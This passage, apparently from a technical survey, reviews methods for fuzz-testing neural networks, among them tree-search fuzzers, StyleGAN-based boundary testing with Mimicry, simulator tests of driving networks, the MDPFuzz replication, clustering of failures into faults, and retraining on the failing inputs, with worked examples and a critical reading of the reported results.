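Suppose the program has visited a position 20 times. It has blurred the region 15 times, with an average reward of 0.5, and brightened it five times, with an average reward of 0.3. With e = 1, blurring scores 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 and brightening scores 0.3 + 0.77 = 1.07, so the program brightens the region again. With e = 0.5, blurring scores higher, with 0.72 against 0.69 for brightening.

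An ordinary coverage-guided fuzzer discards an image that adds no coverage. The tree search can continue from that image and credit the first change with whatever later changes achieve, so it can find useful sequences whose first step achieves nothing by itself. But if no sequence produces any reward, all the averages are zero and the method is no better than guessing. This happened with neuron coverage on the small digit classifier LeNet-1, where neither DeepSmartFuzzer nor its two rivals raised coverage at all.

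DeepSmartFuzzer uses a new search method but still rewards increases in coverage, so the doubts about coverage apply to it too. Demir and colleagues generated about 1,000 inputs with it and with each of two rival tools. On LeNet-1, it reached 205 new states by TensorFuzz's distance measure, compared with 29 for their own version of DeepHunter. The gain in k-multisection coverage was 2.9 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for DeepHunter, and DeepHunter did slightly better in one case, boundary coverage on LeNet-4. The time limits ranged from two to 24 hours, so the comparison doesn't show which tool is faster.

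They counted misclassified images only for DeepSmartFuzzer itself:

| Reward, on LeNet-1 | Rise in coverage | Share of inputs misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | 2.9 points | 17.4% |
| Boundary coverage | 41.7 points | 5.9% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 42.4 points | 5.9% |
| TensorFuzz's distance measure | 205 states | 17.9% |

The percentages in the middle column have different scales, so their rises can't be compared by size. Still, nothing in the table suggests that raising coverage more leads to more faults, and without the same count for the other fuzzers, we can't tell whether planning found more faults than random mutation. Rewarding the tree search for lowering the network's confidence instead would be an easy change and would test the search more directly.

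Li, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, combine evolutionary search with tree search to try to raise three kinds of coverage at once. They argue that the criteria conflict because a neuron's activation can't fall both inside and outside its normal range. This is true for a single input, but a test set can contain inputs of both kinds, and adding one kind never lowers the coverage from the other. They report coverage gains of about 12% on the larger network VGG16 and about 40% on the LeNet family.

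### Searching inside a generative model

DeepJanus needs a hand-built model of the input, and nobody has one for photographs of sharks. A search can instead use a generative network, which produces an image from a list of numbers called the latent vector. The search can then change those numbers rather than the pixels.

In an ordinary generative network, a small change to the latent vector may affect the whole picture. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) uses StyleGAN, which feeds a vector into each of its layers. The first layers mostly control shape and perspective, the middle ones texture, and the last ones colour. Mixing a blue car with a white truck in the last layers changes little except the colour, while mixing them in the first layers changes the shape.

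Their tool, Mimicry, starts from an image that the classifier gets right and looks at the class it considers second most likely. If a 5 looks most like a 6 to the network, Mimicry generates a 6 and mixes the two:

w′ = κ·w₀ + (1 − κ)·w₁

Here w₀ and w₁ are the latent vectors of the two images, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1, with a separate value for each layer. An evolutionary search adjusts the weights to bring the classifier's two confidences as close together as possible. It minimises their difference divided by their sum, so confidences of 0.50 and 0.40 score 0.11, and 0.48 and 0.47 score 0.01.

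Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with DeepJanus and with Sinvad, which adds random changes to the latent vector of an autoencoder. Each tool could query the classifier up to 15,000 times per image. Mimicry's images usually came closest to splitting the classifier evenly between two classes, although on handwritten digits its lead over Sinvad could be due to chance. On ImageNet, Mimicry also strayed less often than Sinvad from the border it was meant to test, with the original class missing from the classifier's top two answers for 7% of Mimicry's images and 59% of Sinvad's.

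About 20 people per dataset then said which classes they could see in the images. "Valid" means they recognised any class, and "original" means they saw the class the image started from.

| Dataset | Mimicry valid | Mimicry original | Sinvad valid | Sinvad original | DeepJanus valid | DeepJanus original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 46% | 79% | 36% | 83% | 69% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothes) | 94% | 42% | 76% | 27% | 82% | 27% |
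| SVHN | 87% | 24% | 67% | 13% | 79% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 47% | 59% | 26% | – | – |
| ImageNet | 71% | 19% | 71% | 24% | – | – |

Mimicry produced the most recognisable images, tied with Sinvad on ImageNet. But on MNIST, people saw the original digit in only 46% of its images and the target digit in another 42%. An image that is half 5 and half 6 should leave a classifier undecided, so many of these inputs reveal no fault. They show where the classifier's border between two digits is, but a person still has to decide whether it is in the wrong place. A developer who wants misclassified digits with a known label would do better with DeepJanus, which kept the original digit in 69% of its images.

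Mimicry is also slow. For 15,000 queries, it took 79 seconds on MNIST and almost seven minutes on ImageNet. Sinvad took three and eight seconds, though it often stopped early on the harder datasets.

A follow-up from February 2026, *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, adds a way to keep Mimicry's images closer to normal. It pulls each latent vector towards the average vector w̄:

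w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting ψ = 1 leaves the vector unchanged. If one number in the vector is 6 and its average is 2, then ψ = 0.6 moves it to 4.4. The study tested several fixed values of ψ and an adaptive version that lowers ψ only for starting images that fail an initial check. It also tested a much simpler search without mixing, which lowers ψ step by step until the classifier's prediction changes.

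The table shows how many starting points each method needed to reach its failures. Two people confirmed that the images counted here were valid examples of their class.

| Dataset | Mixing, no pull | Mixing, best fixed ψ | Mixing, adaptive ψ | Pull alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 from 504 | 20 from 455 | 15 from 161 | 19 from 499 |
| Fashion MNIST | 23 from 431 | 24 from 392 | 22 from 169 | 25 from 93 |
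| CIFAR-10 | 13 from 275 | 16 from 118 | 13 from 255 | 16 from 266 |

The paper calls the ratio of these numbers the fault detection rate, although it measures how many starting points the search uses for each confirmed failure. By that measure, the adaptive version was four times as efficient as plain mixing on MNIST and hardly better on CIFAR-10. According to the abstract, mixing detects faults at a higher rate than the pull alone, but on Fashion MNIST the best version of mixing reached only 13%, compared with 27% for the pull. No single ranking of the methods seems reliable, because each cell of the table covers at most 25 images.

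One odd example is worth a developer's attention. The classifier gave the intended answer for a digit that was unreadable at ψ = 1, but got it wrong at ψ = 0.55, where people could read it. Lowering ψ moves an image towards the average, which should make it easier to recognise, so a failure like this is hard to attribute to a strange input.

### Whole systems in a simulator

A wrong steering angle on one image may not matter, because the network receives another image a moment later and can correct the error. A tester has to let the car drive to find out whether it does. In a simulator, the input is a whole scenario, which can include the shape of the road, the weather, the other traffic and the starting position. The failure is an event, such as a collision or a wheel crossing the line, so the tester doesn't need the awkward tolerance that DeepTest needed for steering angles. Tools such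 as DLFuzz can't be used for this kind of test, because they change one stored image and can't follow the consequences.

Take a car travelling at 20 metres per second when a slower car, at 15, pulls in front of it. Suppose the system takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The gap shrinks by 5 metres before it brakes and by another 2.5 before the speeds match, or 7.5 in all. On a wet road that halves the braking, the total is 10 metres. A fuzzer could use the smallest gap during the drive as its fitness score:

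| Gap when the other car pulls in | Road | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | dry | 4.5 m |
| 9 m | dry | 1.5 m |
| 12 m | wet | 2 m |
| 9 m | wet | collision |

Mutating the traffic in the first row gives the second row, and mutating the weather in the first row gives the third. Both are improvements, so the search keeps them, and crossover produces the collision. As with images, the developer has to limit what the search may change. If the other car pulls in 2 metres ahead, even a system that brakes instantly will hit it, so the collision can't be used to judge the system's quality.

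Simulating a drive in BeamNG can take minutes, while classifying a digit takes milliseconds, so DeepHyperion had ten hours for the car and one for the digits. Zohdinasab's dissertation describes a version of DeepAtash that replaces many full simulations with a fast surrogate model trained to predict how a drive will turn out. In those experiments the surrogate was indispensable for finding failures inside the chosen cells. But it has to predict failures nobody has seen yet, and the search will miss any that it predicts wrongly.

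The BeamNG tests also differed greatly from real driving. Every test took place on flat asphalt between green fields, on a clear day, with no other traffic. The steering networks had learned to imitate the simulator's autopilot from the simulator's own images, so the tests show how they drive in the environment they were trained in. DeepJanus and DeepHyperion can find bends where such a network leaves the lane, but neither experiment tested whether a network trained on real images would leave the road on a real bend of the same shape. Building a few of the failing bends on a test track, along with some that the simulated car handled well, would test this directly.

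### MDPFuzz and its replication

A control policy for a car, a robot or a game-playing program observes a state, picks an action, and then has to deal with the resulting state. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, this is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. In 2022, Pang and colleagues presented MDPFuzz, a fuzzer for such policies. It treats the policy as a black box, so it measures coverage from what happens during a run, without using the neurons.

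MDPFuzz fits a Gaussian mixture model to earlier results. The model is a sum of bell curves, each with its own centre, width and weight, and a result counts as new if its density under the model is low. Suppose earlier results cluster around 0 and 10, and the model has a bell curve of width 1 at each, with equal weights. A new result of 1 has a density of 0.12, so it resembles many earlier results. A result of 5 has a density of about 0.0000015, so it counts as very new, whereas NLC would miss this gap between the clusters.

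Pang and colleagues ran the fuzzer with and without the coverage measure for twelve hours on four tasks, and concluded that the measure helped. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2025) reimplemented the method and repeated the comparison on the same four tasks and three new ones. They also varied the coverage measure's settings, which the original study had not done, and added random testing as another baseline.

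In most cases, the fuzzer found more failures with its coverage guidance switched off. Mazouni and Gotlieb conclude that the coverage model doesn't lead to finding more faults. They varied the model's settings, so a poor choice of settings is unlikely to explain the result. A plausible reason is that new sequences of events aren't necessarily dangerous. A robot can move through a room in many new ways without falling over, and a fuzzer that favors new sequences will keep testing these harmless ones.

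## Counting distinct faults and retraining on them

Most of the comparisons so far count failing inputs, and that count can grow without the tester learning anything. The toy car turns the wrong way whenever rain exceeds 0.075, so a fuzzer that tries the 25 densities from 0.076 to 0.100 reports 25 failures, all on one road image and all with the same cause. Vekariya and colleagues collected 1,539,109 failing images from about 54,000 seeds, an average of 28 per seed, and 125 per seed on CIFAR-100. They leave for future work the question of how many different faults these images expose.

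Suppose fuzzer A finds 1,000 failures, all of them white vans in fog. Fuzzer B finds 50, five of each of ten other kinds, such as cyclists at dusk and signs behind a wet windscreen. Although A finds 20 times as many failures, B finds ten times as many kinds. A developer would learn little from A's images after the first handful. If checking an image takes ten seconds, checking all of A's failures takes almost three hours, and checking B's takes about eight minutes.

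The result with more kinds of fault isn't necessarily more urgent, because some faults occur more often than others. If a white van in fog appears on one drive in 100, and any of B's ten kinds of fault on only one in 10,000, A has found the more urgent problem.

Researchers who count kinds call each wrong output a failure and keep the word "fault" for the underlying cause, as software engineers do.

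### Grouping failures into clusters

In ordinary software, a tester can often trace two crashes to the same line of code. A network has no such line, so Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, estimate the number of distinct faults by grouping failures that look alike:

1. The image classifier VGG-16 turns each failing image into 512 numbers that describe features such as shapes and colours. The researchers add the correct class and the network's wrong answer, for 514 numbers in all.
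2. A program called UMAP reduces these to far fewer numbers while keeping similar images close together. With 514 numbers per image, the points lie so far apart that it is hard to tell where one group ends.
3. A second program, HDBSCAN, looks for regions where the points are dense and makes each one a cluster. It sets isolated points aside as noise.
4. The researchers check the clusters with two numerical scores and by looking at the features of the images in them.

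One of the scores, the silhouette, compares an image's average distance a from the rest of its cluster with its average distance b from the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 1 and b is 4, the silhouette is 0.75. The averages in the study ranged from 0.64 to 0.75, so the clusters were fairly well separated.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped 9,270 failures of a handwritten-digit classifier into 85 clusters and 2,880 failures of a CIFAR-10 classifier into 187. These totals depend on the clustering settings, including the minimum cluster size. They tried more than 500 combinations of settings for each network and kept those with the best scores, but the resulting clusters may not match the true number of faults.

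They also discarded the isolated failures, which numbered between 56 and 213 test images per network. They accept that this underestimates the number of faults but argue that frequent faults matter more. But an isolated image might be the most valuable result for someone using a fuzzer to find rare failures.

The method needs many failures, and these networks produced enough because they were fairly inaccurate. The digit classifier was right only 87.85% of the time. Vekariya and colleagues' network of the same general design reached 98.98%, which leaves about 100 failures in a test set of 10,000. A fuzzer could produce more failures by altering images, but VGG-16 might then group all the foggy images together because of the fog. The number of clusters would then partly reflect how many kinds of noise the developer chose.

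### Diverse test sets and distinct faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues used their count to check whether more varied test sets reveal more distinct faults. They tried three measures of variety, all calculated from VGG-16's features without access to the network under test.

Geometric diversity treats each image's features as an arrow and measures the volume the arrows span:

G = det(V Vᵀ)

Each row of V holds one image's features. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1. If the second image is (0.8, 0.6), closer to the first, the score drops to 0.36, and two identical images score 0. The score is also 0 whenever there are more images than features, so a large test set needs a VGG-16 layer with at least as many outputs as there are images.

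Another measure combines the standard deviations of all the features, but it can overrate a set of two tight groups that are far apart. The last one, normalised compression distance, is based on how well a file-compression program shrinks the images' features together.

To check the measures, the researchers took sets of 100 images of one class and gradually replaced some of them with images from other classes. Geometric diversity rose with every added class, and standard deviation nearly always did. Compression distance hardly changed (0.9895 to 0.9913) and took about an hour per set to compute, so they dropped it.

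They then drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 unaltered images, for six dataset-network pairs. They counted the fault clusters that each set's failures fell into and correlated that count with diversity and seven kinds of coverage.

| Measure | Significant positive correlations, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
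| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise | 0 |

The coverage criteria produced 18 significant positive results out of 210, when chance alone would produce about five. Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude that developers who want to find as many faults as possible should not rely on coverage, and recommend investigating geometric diversity instead.

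Geometric diversity clearly did better, but its correlations were weak. In four of the six pairings they ranged from 0.25 to 0.39, which accounts for at most 15% of the variation between test sets. It is also surprising that all 30 correlations were significant, because with 60 test sets a true correlation of 0.31 would reach significance only about two times in three. This would be less surprising if the sets of different sizes shared many of their images. Repeating the experiment with new random sets would be worthwhile.

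The evaluation may also be circular, because VGG-16's features define both the diversity and the clusters. Aghababaeyan and colleagues partly addressed this by clustering all the test images, including those the network got right. Sets that covered more of these general clusters did not cover more fault clusters. Counting the faults with a different feature extractor would be a more direct check.

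The experiment compared ready-made sets of natural images, so it doesn't show that a fuzzer guided by geometric diversity would find more faults. A cautious first use of geometric diversity would be to pick a varied sample of a fuzzer's failures for people to look at.

### Does each cluster have one cause?

If the failures in a cluster share a cause, fixing some of them should fix the others. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this on the ten largest clusters of two CIFAR-10 networks. They retrained each network on its original training data plus 85% of the failures in one cluster, then tested it on the other 15% and on the remaining clusters, all images that the original network had misclassified. They repeated this five times per cluster.

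| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.64% | 27.74% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 29.80% |

The gap of about 39 points is good evidence that the clusters reflect real differences in how the network fails. The 28 to 30% on other clusters is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that fixing one fault partly fixes related ones, but retraining on any images changes a network somewhat, and the changed network will get some of the old failures right. Retraining on the original data alone would have shown how much of the improvement comes from this effect.

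Something other than a shared cause could also explain the gap. The clustering uses each input's correct and predicted classes, so a cluster might consist mostly of cats that the network misclassified as dogs. After retraining on them, the network might simply predict "cat" more often. Testing it on dogs that it classified correctly before retraining would reveal this.

De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2025), in *TopoMap*, started instead with known causes. They used the tool DeepCrime to plant typical developer mistakes, such as wrong training labels or a bad learning rate. They grouped all the test inputs by their features, without using the network under test, and looked at where the faulty networks did worse than the original.

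For each planted fault, De Vita and colleagues ranked the clusters by the share of inputs affected and added clusters until the drop in accuracy was statistically significant. Across six datasets, this took 9% of the test inputs on average. A random selection of the same size exposed the fault only 65% of the time. The comparison favours the clusters, because they were chosen using the same results they were then scored on. Even so, the failures were clearly concentrated in some regions.

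Their other results are evidence against treating each cluster as one defect. With handwritten digits, one of the 90 clusters helped to expose 68% of the planted faults. Quite different training mistakes therefore showed up in the same images, probably because any weakened network gets these difficult digits wrong. Conversely, when the researchers added noise to a news classifier's training data, they needed 99.5% of the test articles to expose the fault, so one cause was spread over nearly every cluster.

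Planted mistakes of this kind affect all of training, so their effects may spread further than those of a narrow gap in the data, such as a lack of vans in fog. Even so, the number of clusters is better read as a measure of how varied the failures are than as a count of defects. *CAFD* (2026), a method for detecting faults with vision-language models, uses the count to compare test sets and treats each cluster as a distinct root cause, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

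### Retraining on the failures

A programmer can edit a faulty line of code, but developers usually repair a network by adding each failing input, with its correct label, to the training data and retraining. They can reuse the seed's label only if it is still correct after the mutation, since otherwise they would train the network on a wrong answer.

Developers should test the retrained network on clean data, to check that it still performs well there, and on failures left out of retraining, to check that it hasn't just memorised the examples. They should split the failures by seed, so that all variants of one original input stay together. If 20 foggy copies of one photograph go into the training data and five into the test, the network may pass by memorising the photograph.

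Finding many faults and improving the network are different goals. In *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, Rahman and Eisty (2025) ask separately whether the adversarial inputs they select reveal a wider range of faults and whether retraining on those inputs raises accuracy. *RobOT*, which presents a testing method aimed at robustness, warns against assuming that retraining helps.

Fuzzing can also choose training images from the start. The best-known early example is Sensei, which Gao, Saha and colleagues introduced in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Developers had long used data augmentation, which trains networks on randomly altered copies of images. Sensei instead uses a genetic search, the kind of evolutionary search described earlier, to find the most suitable variant of each image. It can also skip the search for many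 images to save time. According to *FuzzAug* (2024), which applies fuzzing to the training data of models that write software tests, Sensei's main insight was that a guided search can find better variants than random choice.

Suppose a road image has three possible variants, and the network's loss is 0.1 on a slightly rotated copy, 0.4 on a darker one and 1.2 on a rainy one. Random augmentation picks each equally often, while a search for the highest loss picks the rainy one, where the network has most to learn. Once training has lowered the loss on rainy copies enough, the search can pick another variant. A fixed collection of failures can't adapt like this because it was found by testing the network before retraining.

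### What retraining achieved in FuzzInsight

Vekariya and colleagues retrained their four networks on the failures found with one coverage criterion and tested them on failures found with the others.

| Dataset | Accuracy on failures before | Accuracy on failures after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.66% | 89.44% |
| SVHN | 7.12% | 68.63% |
| GTSRB | 1.13% | 77.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.39% | 85.44% |

The mean gain was 77.53 percentage points, while the networks lost an average of 0.37 points on the original test set.

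Part of the gain comes from how the fuzzer chose the images. It kept those the original network got wrong, so accuracy was almost certain to rise. A fairer baseline would be a network retrained on the same number of randomly altered images, whether or not they had caused failures. Comparing the two would show what fuzzing adds to ordinary augmentation.

The held-out failures also come from the same seed photographs as the retraining data. Each criterion's search started from these photographs, and on CIFAR-100 equalised sampling found failures from nearly all of them. Most of the held-out CIFAR-100 images are therefore new alterations of photographs that the network has just trained on in another altered form.

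Those photographs came from the original test set, so the small loss on clean data is also less reassuring. But the gain on CIFAR-100 is convincing. With equalised sampling, accuracy on the original test set rose by 3.42 points. The network already classified every seed correctly, so the rise can only have come from test images that were not seeds.

Retraining lowered accuracy by 0.37 points on average, but by 2.01 to 3.1 points on traffic signs, depending on the criterion. (The paper's introduction gives the largest drop as 2.35.) The share of signs the network misread therefore rose more than sevenfold, from 0.31% to at least 2.3%. A developer would have to weigh these extra errors against better performance on altered signs, which may be rare on the road.

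Retraining on a narrow set of failures can lower a model's accuracy on its original test set. With TensorFuzz's narrow seed selection, accuracy fell by 21.05 points on average and by 42.77 on CIFAR-100. Fuzzer A's thousand foggy vans could have a similar effect if they made up much of the retraining data.

### Noise that the network has not seen

All the criteria in that experiment used the same list of mutations, so the networks were retrained and tested on the same kinds of noise. A network can learn to handle one kind of noise completely and remain vulnerable to another. Themis's retraining gains seem to have the same limitation.

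The toy network shows how. Suppose retraining on rain raises the weight of h₁ from 1 to 1.3, so that

z = 1.3h₁ + 2h₂ − 0.5

Rain never changes h₁, which stays at 0.40, so the first term is always 0.52. Even when heavy rain reduces h₂ to zero, z is 0.02 and the car steers left. The network now passes every rain test up to a density of 0.40, where the right half of the image is black.

If a shadow now darkens only the left half by 0.15, h₁ falls to 0.25 and h₂ to 0.05, so z is 0.325 + 0.10 − 0.5 = −0.075, and the car turns right. Retraining raised the amount of shadow needed to cause this fault from just over 0.10 to about 0.13. Retraining to fix the rain fault therefore helped only slightly with shadows, and no test in rain would have revealed that.

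In experiments on real networks, the adversarial defence that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested also helped with everyday perturbations, but training on Mohamed and Huang's synthetic fog brought no measurable benefit even in real fog. Training on fog therefore may not help with rain or glare.

A developer can test this by leaving a whole family of noise out of the retraining data. For example, Vekariya and colleagues' mutations include motion blur and zoom blur. A developer could retrain a network without either and then test it on both, using photographs that were not fuzzing seeds. Leaving out only one would make the test too easy, because a network that has learned to handle motion blur may also handle zoom blur.
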